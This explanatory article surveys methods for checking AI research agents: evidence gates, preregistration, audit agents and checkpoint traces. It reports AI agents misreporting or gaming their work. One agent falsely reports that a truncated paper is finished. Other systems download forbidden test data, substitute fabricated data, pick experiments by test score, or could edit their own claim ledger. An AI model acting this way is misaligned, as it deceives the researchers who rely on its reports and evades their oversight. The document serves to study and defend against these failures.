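Four rules, which Xia and Wang call safety invariants, hold throughout. "Direction lock" stops a worker from changing the main question or what would count as refuting the hypothesis. In the hospital study, it would stop the agent from quietly changing a question about all patients into one about patients whose records happened to match. "Evidence monotonicity" lets workers add evidence or openly mark it invalid, but never erase it. "Gate-bounded admission" keeps a claim out of the paper until it has passed the gate for its class and scope. "Blocker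 conservation" keeps failures, missing files and undecided questions on record.

ResearchLoop keeps this list in the project's repository, where Git, a version-control program, records each change. Xia and Wang give three reasons not to keep it in the agent's own context. The agent that makes a claim could rewrite the claim's entry. The list could also disappear when the session ends, or lose its blocked claims when the harness compacts the conversation. Finally, a conversation keeps no reliable history of who changed a claim's status, when, and on what evidence.

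This puts the ledger outside the agent's conversation, but the system consists of scripts, Git and conventions about who may edit which file. An agent with write access to the repository could probably still change "blocked" to "admitted", though the change would show in the Git history unless the agent rewrote that too.

### A gate for the drug-response claim

Suppose the hospital agent wants to write that the new predictor is 4 points more accurate on the study's 1,000 patients. A gate in ResearchLoop's format might look like this:

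```
gate: G_DRUG_001
claim_class: empirical_effectiveness
required_artifacts:
  - type: analysis_script
    path: "scripts/compare.py"
    check: existence
  - type: run_manifest
    path: "runs/*/manifest.json"
    check: existence
  - type: comparison_table
    path: "results/comparison.csv"
    check: existence
pass_condition: all
```

All three files exist at the end of the run, so this gate would accept the false claim. Checking their hashes as well wouldn't help.

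ResearchLoop also allows a gate to check a file's contents. A better gate would add this requirement:

```
  - type: patient_check
    path: "checks/patients.txt"
    check: content_match
    expected: "approved=1000 compared=1000 missing=0"
```

The `expected` line is an addition, since the published format doesn't show how to specify the contents. A script that the agent can't edit has to write the patient file, because the agent might copy "1,000" from its instructions. The script would take the hospital group's list of 1,000 patients and count those with a recorded response and a prediction from both predictors.

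At the end of the original run, the script would report 880 patients compared and 120 missing. The gate would fail, and the ledger would list the claim as blocked, with the reason. The analyst could have the agent repair the join, or make a narrower claim about the 880 patients and disclose that it excludes one hospital's missing patients.

The better gate still catches only the mistake it was written to check for. If the comparison script had swapped the two predictors' scores, all 1,000 patients would be present and the gate would admit a claim with the predictors reversed.

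ResearchLoop's own central claim, that the system reduces unsupported claims, went through a gate of the weaker kind. The gate, as printed, checks only that records of controlled runs, a fixed baseline and a file of audit labels exist. The claim would also have passed if the labels had shown an increase in unsupported claims. The gate wasn't the only safeguard, because people decide the scope of claims and what goes into the paper, but it did little to verify this one.

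### What ResearchLoop's controlled study measured

To test the system, Xia and Wang gave one model, Qwen3.6-27B, 16 made-up research tasks in software engineering, such as finding the cause of a slowdown or reconciling experiments that disagree. Each task came with files such as logs and benchmark results, and the model had to write a report. The model did each task three times under each of six sets of instructions, with a different random seed and degree of randomness each time. A script picked out the claims in each report and labelled them supported or unsupported.

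| Instructions | Unsupported claims, approximate | Difference from the full protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Full protocol | 4.9% | – |
| Ordinary prompt | 13.3% | +8.43 points |
| Step-by-step prompt | 13.4% | +8.47 points |
| Protocol without the evidence gate | 10.3% | +5.41 points |
| Protocol without the structure of research questions | 8.3% | +3.39 points |
| Protocol without the audit gate | 10.7% | +5.82 points |

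The paper's text gives the differences rather than the rates. It reports that the full protocol cut unsupported claims by 8.43 percentage points, or 63.3%, compared with the ordinary prompt, which implies a fall from about 13.3% to 4.9%. The other rates can be calculated from these two.

The effects of the protocol's three parts must overlap, because the increases from removing each part add up to 14.6 points, well above the total benefit of 8.43.

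Sixteen tasks are also too few for a firm conclusion. Comparing per-task results with those from the ordinary prompt gives a p-value of 0.081, so a difference at least this large would occur about 8% of the time if the protocol had no effect. The test was unpaired, although both sets of results come from the same 16 tasks. A paired test might have given a clearer answer.

An earlier experiment is harder to reconcile with these results. In 225 runs, Xia and Wang found that the evidence gate had no effect on the quality of claims. In their ledger, they call this a "properly powered negative result". They say the later study, which found a benefit, had limited power.

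The script was corrected between the two experiments because it had been counting introductory sentences as unsupported claims. The error had mainly affected reports written without the gate, raising their rate of unsupported claims, so correcting it should have made the gate look less useful. The correction therefore doesn't explain why a benefit appeared. The ledger was useful here because it kept the negative result on record.

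The bigger problem is that the script didn't check whether the evidence agreed with the claim. It counted a claim as supported if it referred to a file, table, metric or computation that existed in the task's folder, and as unsupported otherwise. "The new predictor is 4 points better on 1,000 patients (`comparison.csv`)" would count as supported if the file existed, even if it showed no improvement. ResearchLoop tells the model to tie its claims to evidence, so the study partly measured whether the model followed that instruction. The paper also reports "trace completeness", which is the share of supported claims and so isn't a separate result.

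The full protocol also led the model to make fewer claims. This is an improvement if the model left out only claims it couldn't support. If it also left out sound findings, the reports became less useful, and the rate of unsupported claims wouldn't show that. In a better test, people who didn't know which instructions the model had received would judge whether the evidence supports each claim and whether the report omits anything important.

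Xia and Wang built the system, chose the tasks and wrote the rules for labelling claims. They acknowledge many of the limits: the tasks are synthetic, they tested only one model, and no human judged the claims. They also say that a claim with a complete trace can be scientifically weak, that gates may turn into paperwork, and that they haven't shown ResearchLoop to be better than a checklist.

A further experiment avoids the problem with citations because official tests decided the outcome. It used SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems divided into substeps. Of 50 substeps from 15 problems, a coding agent passed 7 with ordinary prompts and 24 with ResearchLoop. Rerunning the tests in a sandbox gave the same verdict on all 100 programs, which confirms the scoring but doesn't show that the agent would do as well a second time.

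The reported p-value of 0.0004 makes the result look more certain than it is, because each condition was run only once and substeps of the same problem are related. The experiment also provides more evidence about writing code than about admitting claims. The protocol may have helped by making the agent check its work, in which case a simple instruction to do so might have achieved much of the same gain.

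### Fixing the criteria in advance

A researcher who sets a gate after seeing the result can choose one the result will pass. Preregistration guards against this by having researchers write down their hypotheses, methods and criteria before they collect the data. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) used preregistration in *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap of Distilled Deciders*, a project in which Claude and GPT agents proposed experiments, wrote and ran the code, and drafted analyses. They studied a small model that had learned to play a shooting game by imitating a scripted player, and asked why it did worse than that player in real time.

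The researchers used three main safeguards besides their own review:

- Before an experiment, they fixed its text, including numerical criteria for the verdict, and computed a hash of it.
- They first ran each analysis script on positive controls, where it should find an effect, and on negative controls, where it shouldn't.
- Scripts produced the reported numbers from the log files, and an automatic check compared the paper's numbers with those files.

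Outsiders can treat the hash as proof that the text came before the data only if one of them received it in time.

Retraining improved the model's shooting accuracy by 2.6 percentage points on new games. But the preregistered definition of "strong success" also required the remaining loss from poorer decisions to be at most 2 points, and it was 3.7, so the paper reports only a partial success.

Shin and colleagues say that their checks caught two errors. The first was a misleading statistic from a pilot, in which the model appeared to agree with the scripted player on only 69.7% of its own decisions. That figure included decisions made after the ammunition had run out, when choosing to fire made no difference. Without such decisions, and with more games, agreement was 88.8%. In the second, an AI agent asked to typeset the paper cut the text from 7,545 words to about 1,100 and reported that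 it had finished.

There is little evidence that the listed safeguards caught these errors. According to the paper's supplement, the shortened draft was exposed by counts of words, pages and citations, which aren't among the safeguards. The supplement doesn't say how anyone noticed the problem with the ammunition.

The researchers had to discard one experiment because it failed a preregistered check. They recorded the timing of 150 games and replayed it in a version of the game that waits for each decision. The results could count only if at least 90% of the replays matched the originals exactly in shots, hits and kills, and none did. The program did not count shots fired while a button was held down, so 124 replays had more kills than shots. It had passed its own self-test, but that test compared it with another program that worked the same way, so only a comparison with the real games could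 reveal the fault.

The project's own list of studies also shows some limits of preregistration. Three of the 28 studies have no fixed text, although the paper says that every experiment had one. The researchers promised to report the results of two others whatever the outcome, but withdrew both because of an outside service's terms, so readers know only that those results are missing.

In the hospital study, the analyst could preregister that the comparison must cover all 1,000 patients. As a negative control, the agent could compare the established predictor with itself, which should give a difference of zero. But the difference would also be zero on only 880 patients, so this control would miss the faulty join. An automatic check that the "4 points" in the report matches the output file would miss it too. To expose the faulty join, the control would need test tables in which some patient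 numbers begin with a zero in one table but not in the other.

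## Auditing finished research

Suppose the hospital report has passed its gates and is ready to publish. The analyst can still ask for an audit by a person or an audit agent that took no part in the work. A gate applies rules that someone wrote in advance, whereas an auditor can follow up anything that looks odd. An audit usually has four stages:

1. The auditor splits the report into claims that can each be true or false on their own.
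2. For each claim, the auditor looks for the evidence, such as a table, a log entry, some code or a passage in a cited paper.
3. If the evidence is a calculation, the auditor repeats it, starting as far back in the data as possible.
4. The auditor records whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it open.

The hospital agent's main sentence, "4 points better on 1,000 patients", contains at least three claims:

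| Claim | What the auditor finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The comparison covers 1,000 patients | The joined table has 880 rows | Contradicted |
| The new predictor is 4 points more accurate on the patients compared | Recomputing from the joined table gives 4 points | Supported |
| It is 4 points more accurate on all 1,000 | No calculation covers the missing 120 | Open until someone repairs the join |

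An auditor who checked the sentence as a whole might find the 4 points in the comparison table and approve it.

### Measuring how easily a report can be audited

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, February 2026) proposes a standard for agents that write research reports. It argues that agents can now write reports so easily that checking them has become the bottleneck. It defines a research agent as auditable only if independent reviewers can verify its claims with far less effort than it took to produce them. Reviewers may use the report, its cited sources and a provenance graph, but shouldn't have to repeat experiments or reconstruct the reasoning from logs.

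The graph contains sources, reasoning steps and claims. Each link has a type, such as "supports" or "contradicts". The standard has four measures:

```
provenance coverage        = claims with a complete path back to sources / all claims
provenance soundness       = citations whose source supports the claim / all citations
contradiction transparency = conflicts between sources that the agent reports / all such conflicts
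audit effort               = average minutes an expert needs to verify a claim
```

To check soundness, a program scores how strongly a source implies the claim that cites it, on a scale from 0 to 1. A citation counts as sound if its score is above a threshold chosen for the field.

These measures separate faults that a single score would hide. A report can have full coverage and poor soundness if every claim cites a real paper but those papers don't support the claims. But the averages give every claim equal weight. If the hospital report had 20 claims with one citation each, and only the citation for the 4-point lead was unsound, its soundness would be 95%.

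Contradiction transparency is hard to measure because someone has to know about every conflict. If nobody notices that 1,000 patients became 880, that conflict is missing from both the numerator and the denominator. Rasheed and colleagues also suggest estimating audit effort automatically from the number of steps and sources behind a claim. By that estimate, a graph that left out the join at step 9 would look easier to audit than a complete one.

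The ban on repeating experiments makes sense for literature reviews, where the evidence is text, but less sense for data analysis. Recomputing the hospital comparison may take seconds and is the only way to learn the lead over all 1,000 patients. The proposal illustrates its measures with a made-up example and doesn't test whether reports that score well are more often correct.

### When the reviewer has only the writer's evidence

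Many research systems include a reviewer agent that criticises the draft. Rasheed and colleagues warn that this reviewer often works from the same evidence as the writer. It can check that the draft agrees with the evidence but may miss a mistake made before the evidence existed.

Suppose the hospital agent had honestly written "4 points better on 880 patients". A reviewer with the draft, the joined table and the comparison would find that all three agreed. The reviewer would need the original request or the two original tables to discover that the study should have had 1,000 patients.

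A reviewer can miss a mistaken goal in the same way. Rasheed and colleagues describe a case in which a system called The AI Scientist was supposed to train neural networks with fewer resources. Its method raised both accuracy and resource use, but its paper presented the result as better efficiency. A reviewer who checked only whether the accuracy figures matched the experiments would have approved the paper.

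AI reviews can still be useful. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers raised many of the objections that human experts made later. But an auditor should get the original request and the raw data as well as the material the writer chose to cite.

### DiscoveryAgent's checkpoint tree

*DiscoveryAgent* describes a research system designed to give auditors more than the draft. The system works in rounds, each testing one hypothesis. A director agent sends queries to other agents, which write code or search the web and report back. Between rounds, a scientist can question an audit agent about the work so far and choose or rewrite the next hypothesis.

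The system saves a checkpoint for every query and arranges the checkpoints in a tree. In simplified form, part of it looks like this:

```
run
└─ round 5
   ├─ settings, hypothesis and log
   ├─ round report, before and after the system adds it to its memory
   ├─ query 1
   │  ├─ full state: conversations, results so far, running report
   │  └─ readable version of the query and its result
   └─ query 2
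      └─ ...
```

The code, data and figures are in a separate folder under version control, and each commit is labeled with its round and query number. An auditor can therefore see what the agents had read and which files existed at a given point. The auditor can also start with a round's report and open individual queries only where something needs checking.

The audit agents come in two forms. The read-only form can search and read the record but has no tools for editing files or fetching web pages. It also has shell commands, which can normally change files, so keeping it read-only also depends on the environment it runs in. The other form can write and run code, but it works in a separate folder and can't change the original research, so nobody will confuse its new scripts with the ones under audit.

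In the hospital study, a read-only auditor could find the 880 rows if a checkpoint contained them. An auditor that can run code could load both original tables, restore the missing zeros and calculate the lead across all 1,000 patients.

### Finding altered claims

The developers first tested whether an auditor could tell when a report misrepresented its own research. They used three systems: DiscoveryAgent, the research system Kosmos (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025), and a general coding agent. Each had built a program to classify variable stars, whose brightness changes.

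The developers took 50 claims from each system's final report and altered 25 of them, mostly to make the results look better. They did this five times with different selections of claims. Some alterations changed a number or a sample size, while others exaggerated an effect, removed a stated limitation or described a validation that never took place.

The auditor, GPT-5.6 Sol, labelled each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain. With DiscoveryAgent's trace, its F1 was 0.965. An auditor that found 24 of the 25 altered claims and wrongly flagged one sound claim would get about the same score.

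With the report alone, the auditor's F1 fell to 0.268 for DiscoveryAgent, and was 0.135 for Kosmos and 0.315 for the coding agent. Calling every claim misrepresented would have scored 0.67, so these figures mean that the auditor missed most of the alterations. If at least half of the claims it flagged were misrepresented, an F1 of 0.268 means that it caught only 4 or 5 of the 25 alterations.

The auditors did less well with the traces of Kosmos and the coding agent than with DiscoveryAgent's, and the gap widened when the developers used two smaller models as auditors. In several cases the evidence was in the trace but hard to find:

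| Trace | Alteration | Auditors that caught it | Where the evidence was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosmos | Share of stars with data in one colour band raised from 44.3% to 58.7% | 3 of 6 | In a separate output that the data summary only pointed to |
| Kosmos | Rate of confusion between two rare classes lowered from 43% to 34% | 5 of 9 | Inside a notebook's output, not in the main results table |
| Coding agent | Scores for rare classes inflated | 7 of 9 | Among summaries that mixed figures from different versions of the model |
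| Coding agent | Removal of a warning that the same data had served to choose the model and to evaluate it | 0 of 3 | Spread over separate experiments |

These cases support the developers' argument that a trace has to be organised as well as complete. The comparison between systems is less certain, because each system had its own report and therefore its own altered claims. Language models rated how hard each alteration was to spot, without being told which system the claim came from, and DiscoveryAgent's advantage remained among claims of similar difficulty. But DiscoveryAgent's developers ran the whole test, and nobody else has published a replication.

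Every altered claim in this test disagreed with the trace, and every unaltered claim counted as correct. The score therefore measures how well an auditor finds misreporting, but is weak evidence of how well it finds mistakes in the research itself. The hospital run has both kinds of error. The agent reported "1,000 patients" from a table of 880, and an auditor like this one would probably notice if the trace contained the row count. If the agent had written "880 patients", the claim would match the trace and count as correct, even though the join was faulty.

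### The study with human reviewers

The developers then tested whether audit agents help people. They had an audit agent write a paper about an unfinished DiscoveryAgent project, which predicted how mutations affect proteins. Language models suggested 75 errors to insert. The developers removed duplicates, easy ones and nearly impossible ones, which left 36 in the paper.

Eight reviewers each had an hour to find errors. Four received the paper and the code and could not use AI tools. The other four also received the checkpoints and a read-only audit agent.

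| | Paper and code | With checkpoints and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Findings per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Different inserted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Findings that matched an inserted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

The difference is large, but the groups were tiny, so one or two unusually good reviewers could have changed it a lot. The reviewers also timed themselves. Because the first group had no AI help, the study can't separate the benefit of the checkpoints from that of having an AI assistant. In a fairer comparison, the first group would have had an ordinary coding agent that could read the paper and the code.

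Even with the audit agent, the average reviewer found only about a tenth of the 36 errors. The paper's abstract reports that these reviewers found 14 times as many "valid errors", but the study counted only inserted ones. Some of the 39 findings that matched no inserted error may have been real faults in the paper.

The audit agents also made mistakes. In one session, the agent reported a statistical inconsistency. When the reviewer pointed to a figure that contradicted this claim, the agent recognised that it had confused two quantities and withdrew the objection. A reviewer who trusted the agent more would have reported an error that didn't exist.

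### The downloaded test data

The strongest example of an audit that changed the research comes from the same protein project, which used ProteinGym, a public collection of measurements. The developers had set aside some of these measurements as test data and told DiscoveryAgent not to obtain them. A system that has seen the test data can score well without being able to predict anything new.

An audit agent noticed that the project was using stored predictions, traced them to a download of the test data, and identified the round in which the download happened. The developers restored the checkpoint from the end of round 5 and repeated the research from there, which preserved five rounds of sound work. They also blocked the web addresses of known ProteinGym results and restricted the agent's access to files. Later audits found no further use of the test data.

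Nobody had planted this violation, and the audit located it precisely enough that it could be fixed. But a list of blocked addresses can't cover copies of the data that the developers don't know about.

DiscoveryAgent's developers also found that Kosmos had retrieved labels and scores for the same benchmark from the internet, so they excluded it from the protein comparison. They kept DiscoveryAgent's repaired run, which came third of 113 methods. They could restore and restrict their own system but had much less control over Kosmos, which they used through its owner's website. Still, the comparison can't show how Kosmos would have done without the labels.

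### Mistakes within the research

DiscoveryAgent's audits also found some scientific errors. In a study of immune cells, the system had to identify paralogs, which are genes that descend from a common ancestral gene. It grouped genes by the first letters of their names, so all genes starting with "CD" became one family. Genes whose names start with the same letters don't necessarily share an ancestor, and the error undermined the conclusion of the whole round.

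In the same study, the system reported that one class of genes was especially likely to be a target for drugs. An audit agent repeated the analysis, adjusting for scientists having studied some genes much more than others. Most of the association weakened, and only the link with small-molecule drugs remained. These examples show that an audit can do more than compare a report with its trace. They don't show how many such errors the audits missed, because the total is unknown.

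In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for faults of this kind in two research systems they had not built, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task in which a program must learn a hidden rule about sequences of coloured shapes, so the systems couldn't have seen the answers in training. In one test they secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data. Even a program that had learned the rule perfectly could then score only about 80% or 70%.

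In four of 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported a score above 97% after replacing the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it had made up. Its papers didn't always disclose this. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of its 20 runs and disclosed it in neither.

Luo and colleagues also tested how the systems choose which experiment to report. They gave each system five finished experiments, then swapped the test scores so that the best experiment on the training and validation data had the worst test score. The AI Scientist v2 never picked the experiment with the worst training and validation results before the swap, but picked it 49% of the time afterward. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%. Choosing by test score inflates the published score, and readers can't detect this because the paper describes only the chosen experiment.

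The researchers built an auditor from the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash and tested it on four kinds of fault. For each kind, half of the projects had the fault. Where a fault was rare, they inserted it by editing the code and logs.

| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 51% | 74% |
| Faulty projects caught | 47% | 78% |
| Sound projects wrongly flagged | 44% | 30% |
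| F1 | 0.48 | 0.75 |

Given only the paper, the auditor did about as well as a coin toss. Adding the logs and code helped a lot, which supports the recommendation by Luo and colleagues that journals require both for AI-generated research. But the false alarms would be a serious problem in practice. If one project in ten had a given fault, about 78% of the auditor's reports of that fault would be wrong.

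The F1 of 0.75 is well below the 0.965 in DiscoveryAgent's test. Part of the gap may come from the older auditing model, but the task was also harder. To judge whether an experiment was sound, an auditor has to know how the agent should have run it, which takes more than comparing a number in a report with a number in a log.

### Independent reproduction

An auditor can confirm that a result follows from the data and still not know whether it could be a coincidence. In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), who had no part in building Kosmos, checked for coincidence in three claims it had made about radiation biology. They reconstructed each analysis, then repeated it with thousands of randomly chosen genes to see how often these gave an equally strong result.

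| Kosmos's claim | Result of the test | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Cells' capacity to respond to DNA damage predicts how strongly p53, a protective gene, responds to radiation | 75.6% of random gene sets had a correlation at least as strong | Refuted |
| Activity of the gene CDO1 predicts part of breast cancer cells' response to radiation | 0.39% of random genes had a correlation at least as strong | Supported |
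| A set of 12 genes predicts whether prostate cancer returns after treatment | It ranked patients better than about 98% of random sets, but 37% of random sets had at least as large an effect | Uncertain |

The second claim also named another gene, OGT, which did no better than an ordinary random gene.

"Refuted" is too strong for the first claim, because the test used only four types of cell. Even a perfect ranking of four would arise by chance about 8% of the time, so the data couldn't settle the question either way. Kosmos still shouldn't have presented the link as a discovery.

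The support for CDO1 is also weaker than it looks. A share of 0.39% means that 39 of the 10,000 random genes did at least as well. If Kosmos found CDO1 by searching through thousands of genes in the same data, it would probably find one like this even if none of them mattered. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that they tested the claims on the data Kosmos had used. New cells would be a much better test.

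Reproduction is independent when other people collect the data or at least write their own analysis. *DiscoveryAgent* uses the term more loosely. In its Florida home insurance study, "independent reproduction" meant that the project's own audit agents reanalysed the same government survey and added more years of data. That can expose calculation mistakes, but not a bias in the survey. In its astronomy study, the developers retrained the system's models on a separately assembled sample of galaxies. This is a stronger test, though the sample came from the same sky surveys and about 27% of its test galaxies were already in the original research data. Leaving those galaxies out didn't change the ranking of the models.

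For the hospital study, the possible checks differ in what they start from:

| Check | Starting point | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the report with the trace | The stored run | The comparison covered 880 patients, if the trace has the count |
| Audit agent recomputes the result | The two original tables | The lead over all 1,000 patients |
| Second team, same patients | The hospitals' databases and the research question | Whether the result depends on the first agent's choices |
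| Second team, new patients | Patients from other hospitals | Whether the lead holds beyond this group |

Even with the original databases, a second team could repeat the first agent's mistake, since common software drops leading zeros when it reads patient IDs as numbers. Testing the claim on new patients would be the strongest check, but also the most expensive. If the lead disappeared, the second team couldn't tell from its own data whether the new patients were different or the first study was wrong. To find out, someone would still have to go back through the trace to the join at step 9.
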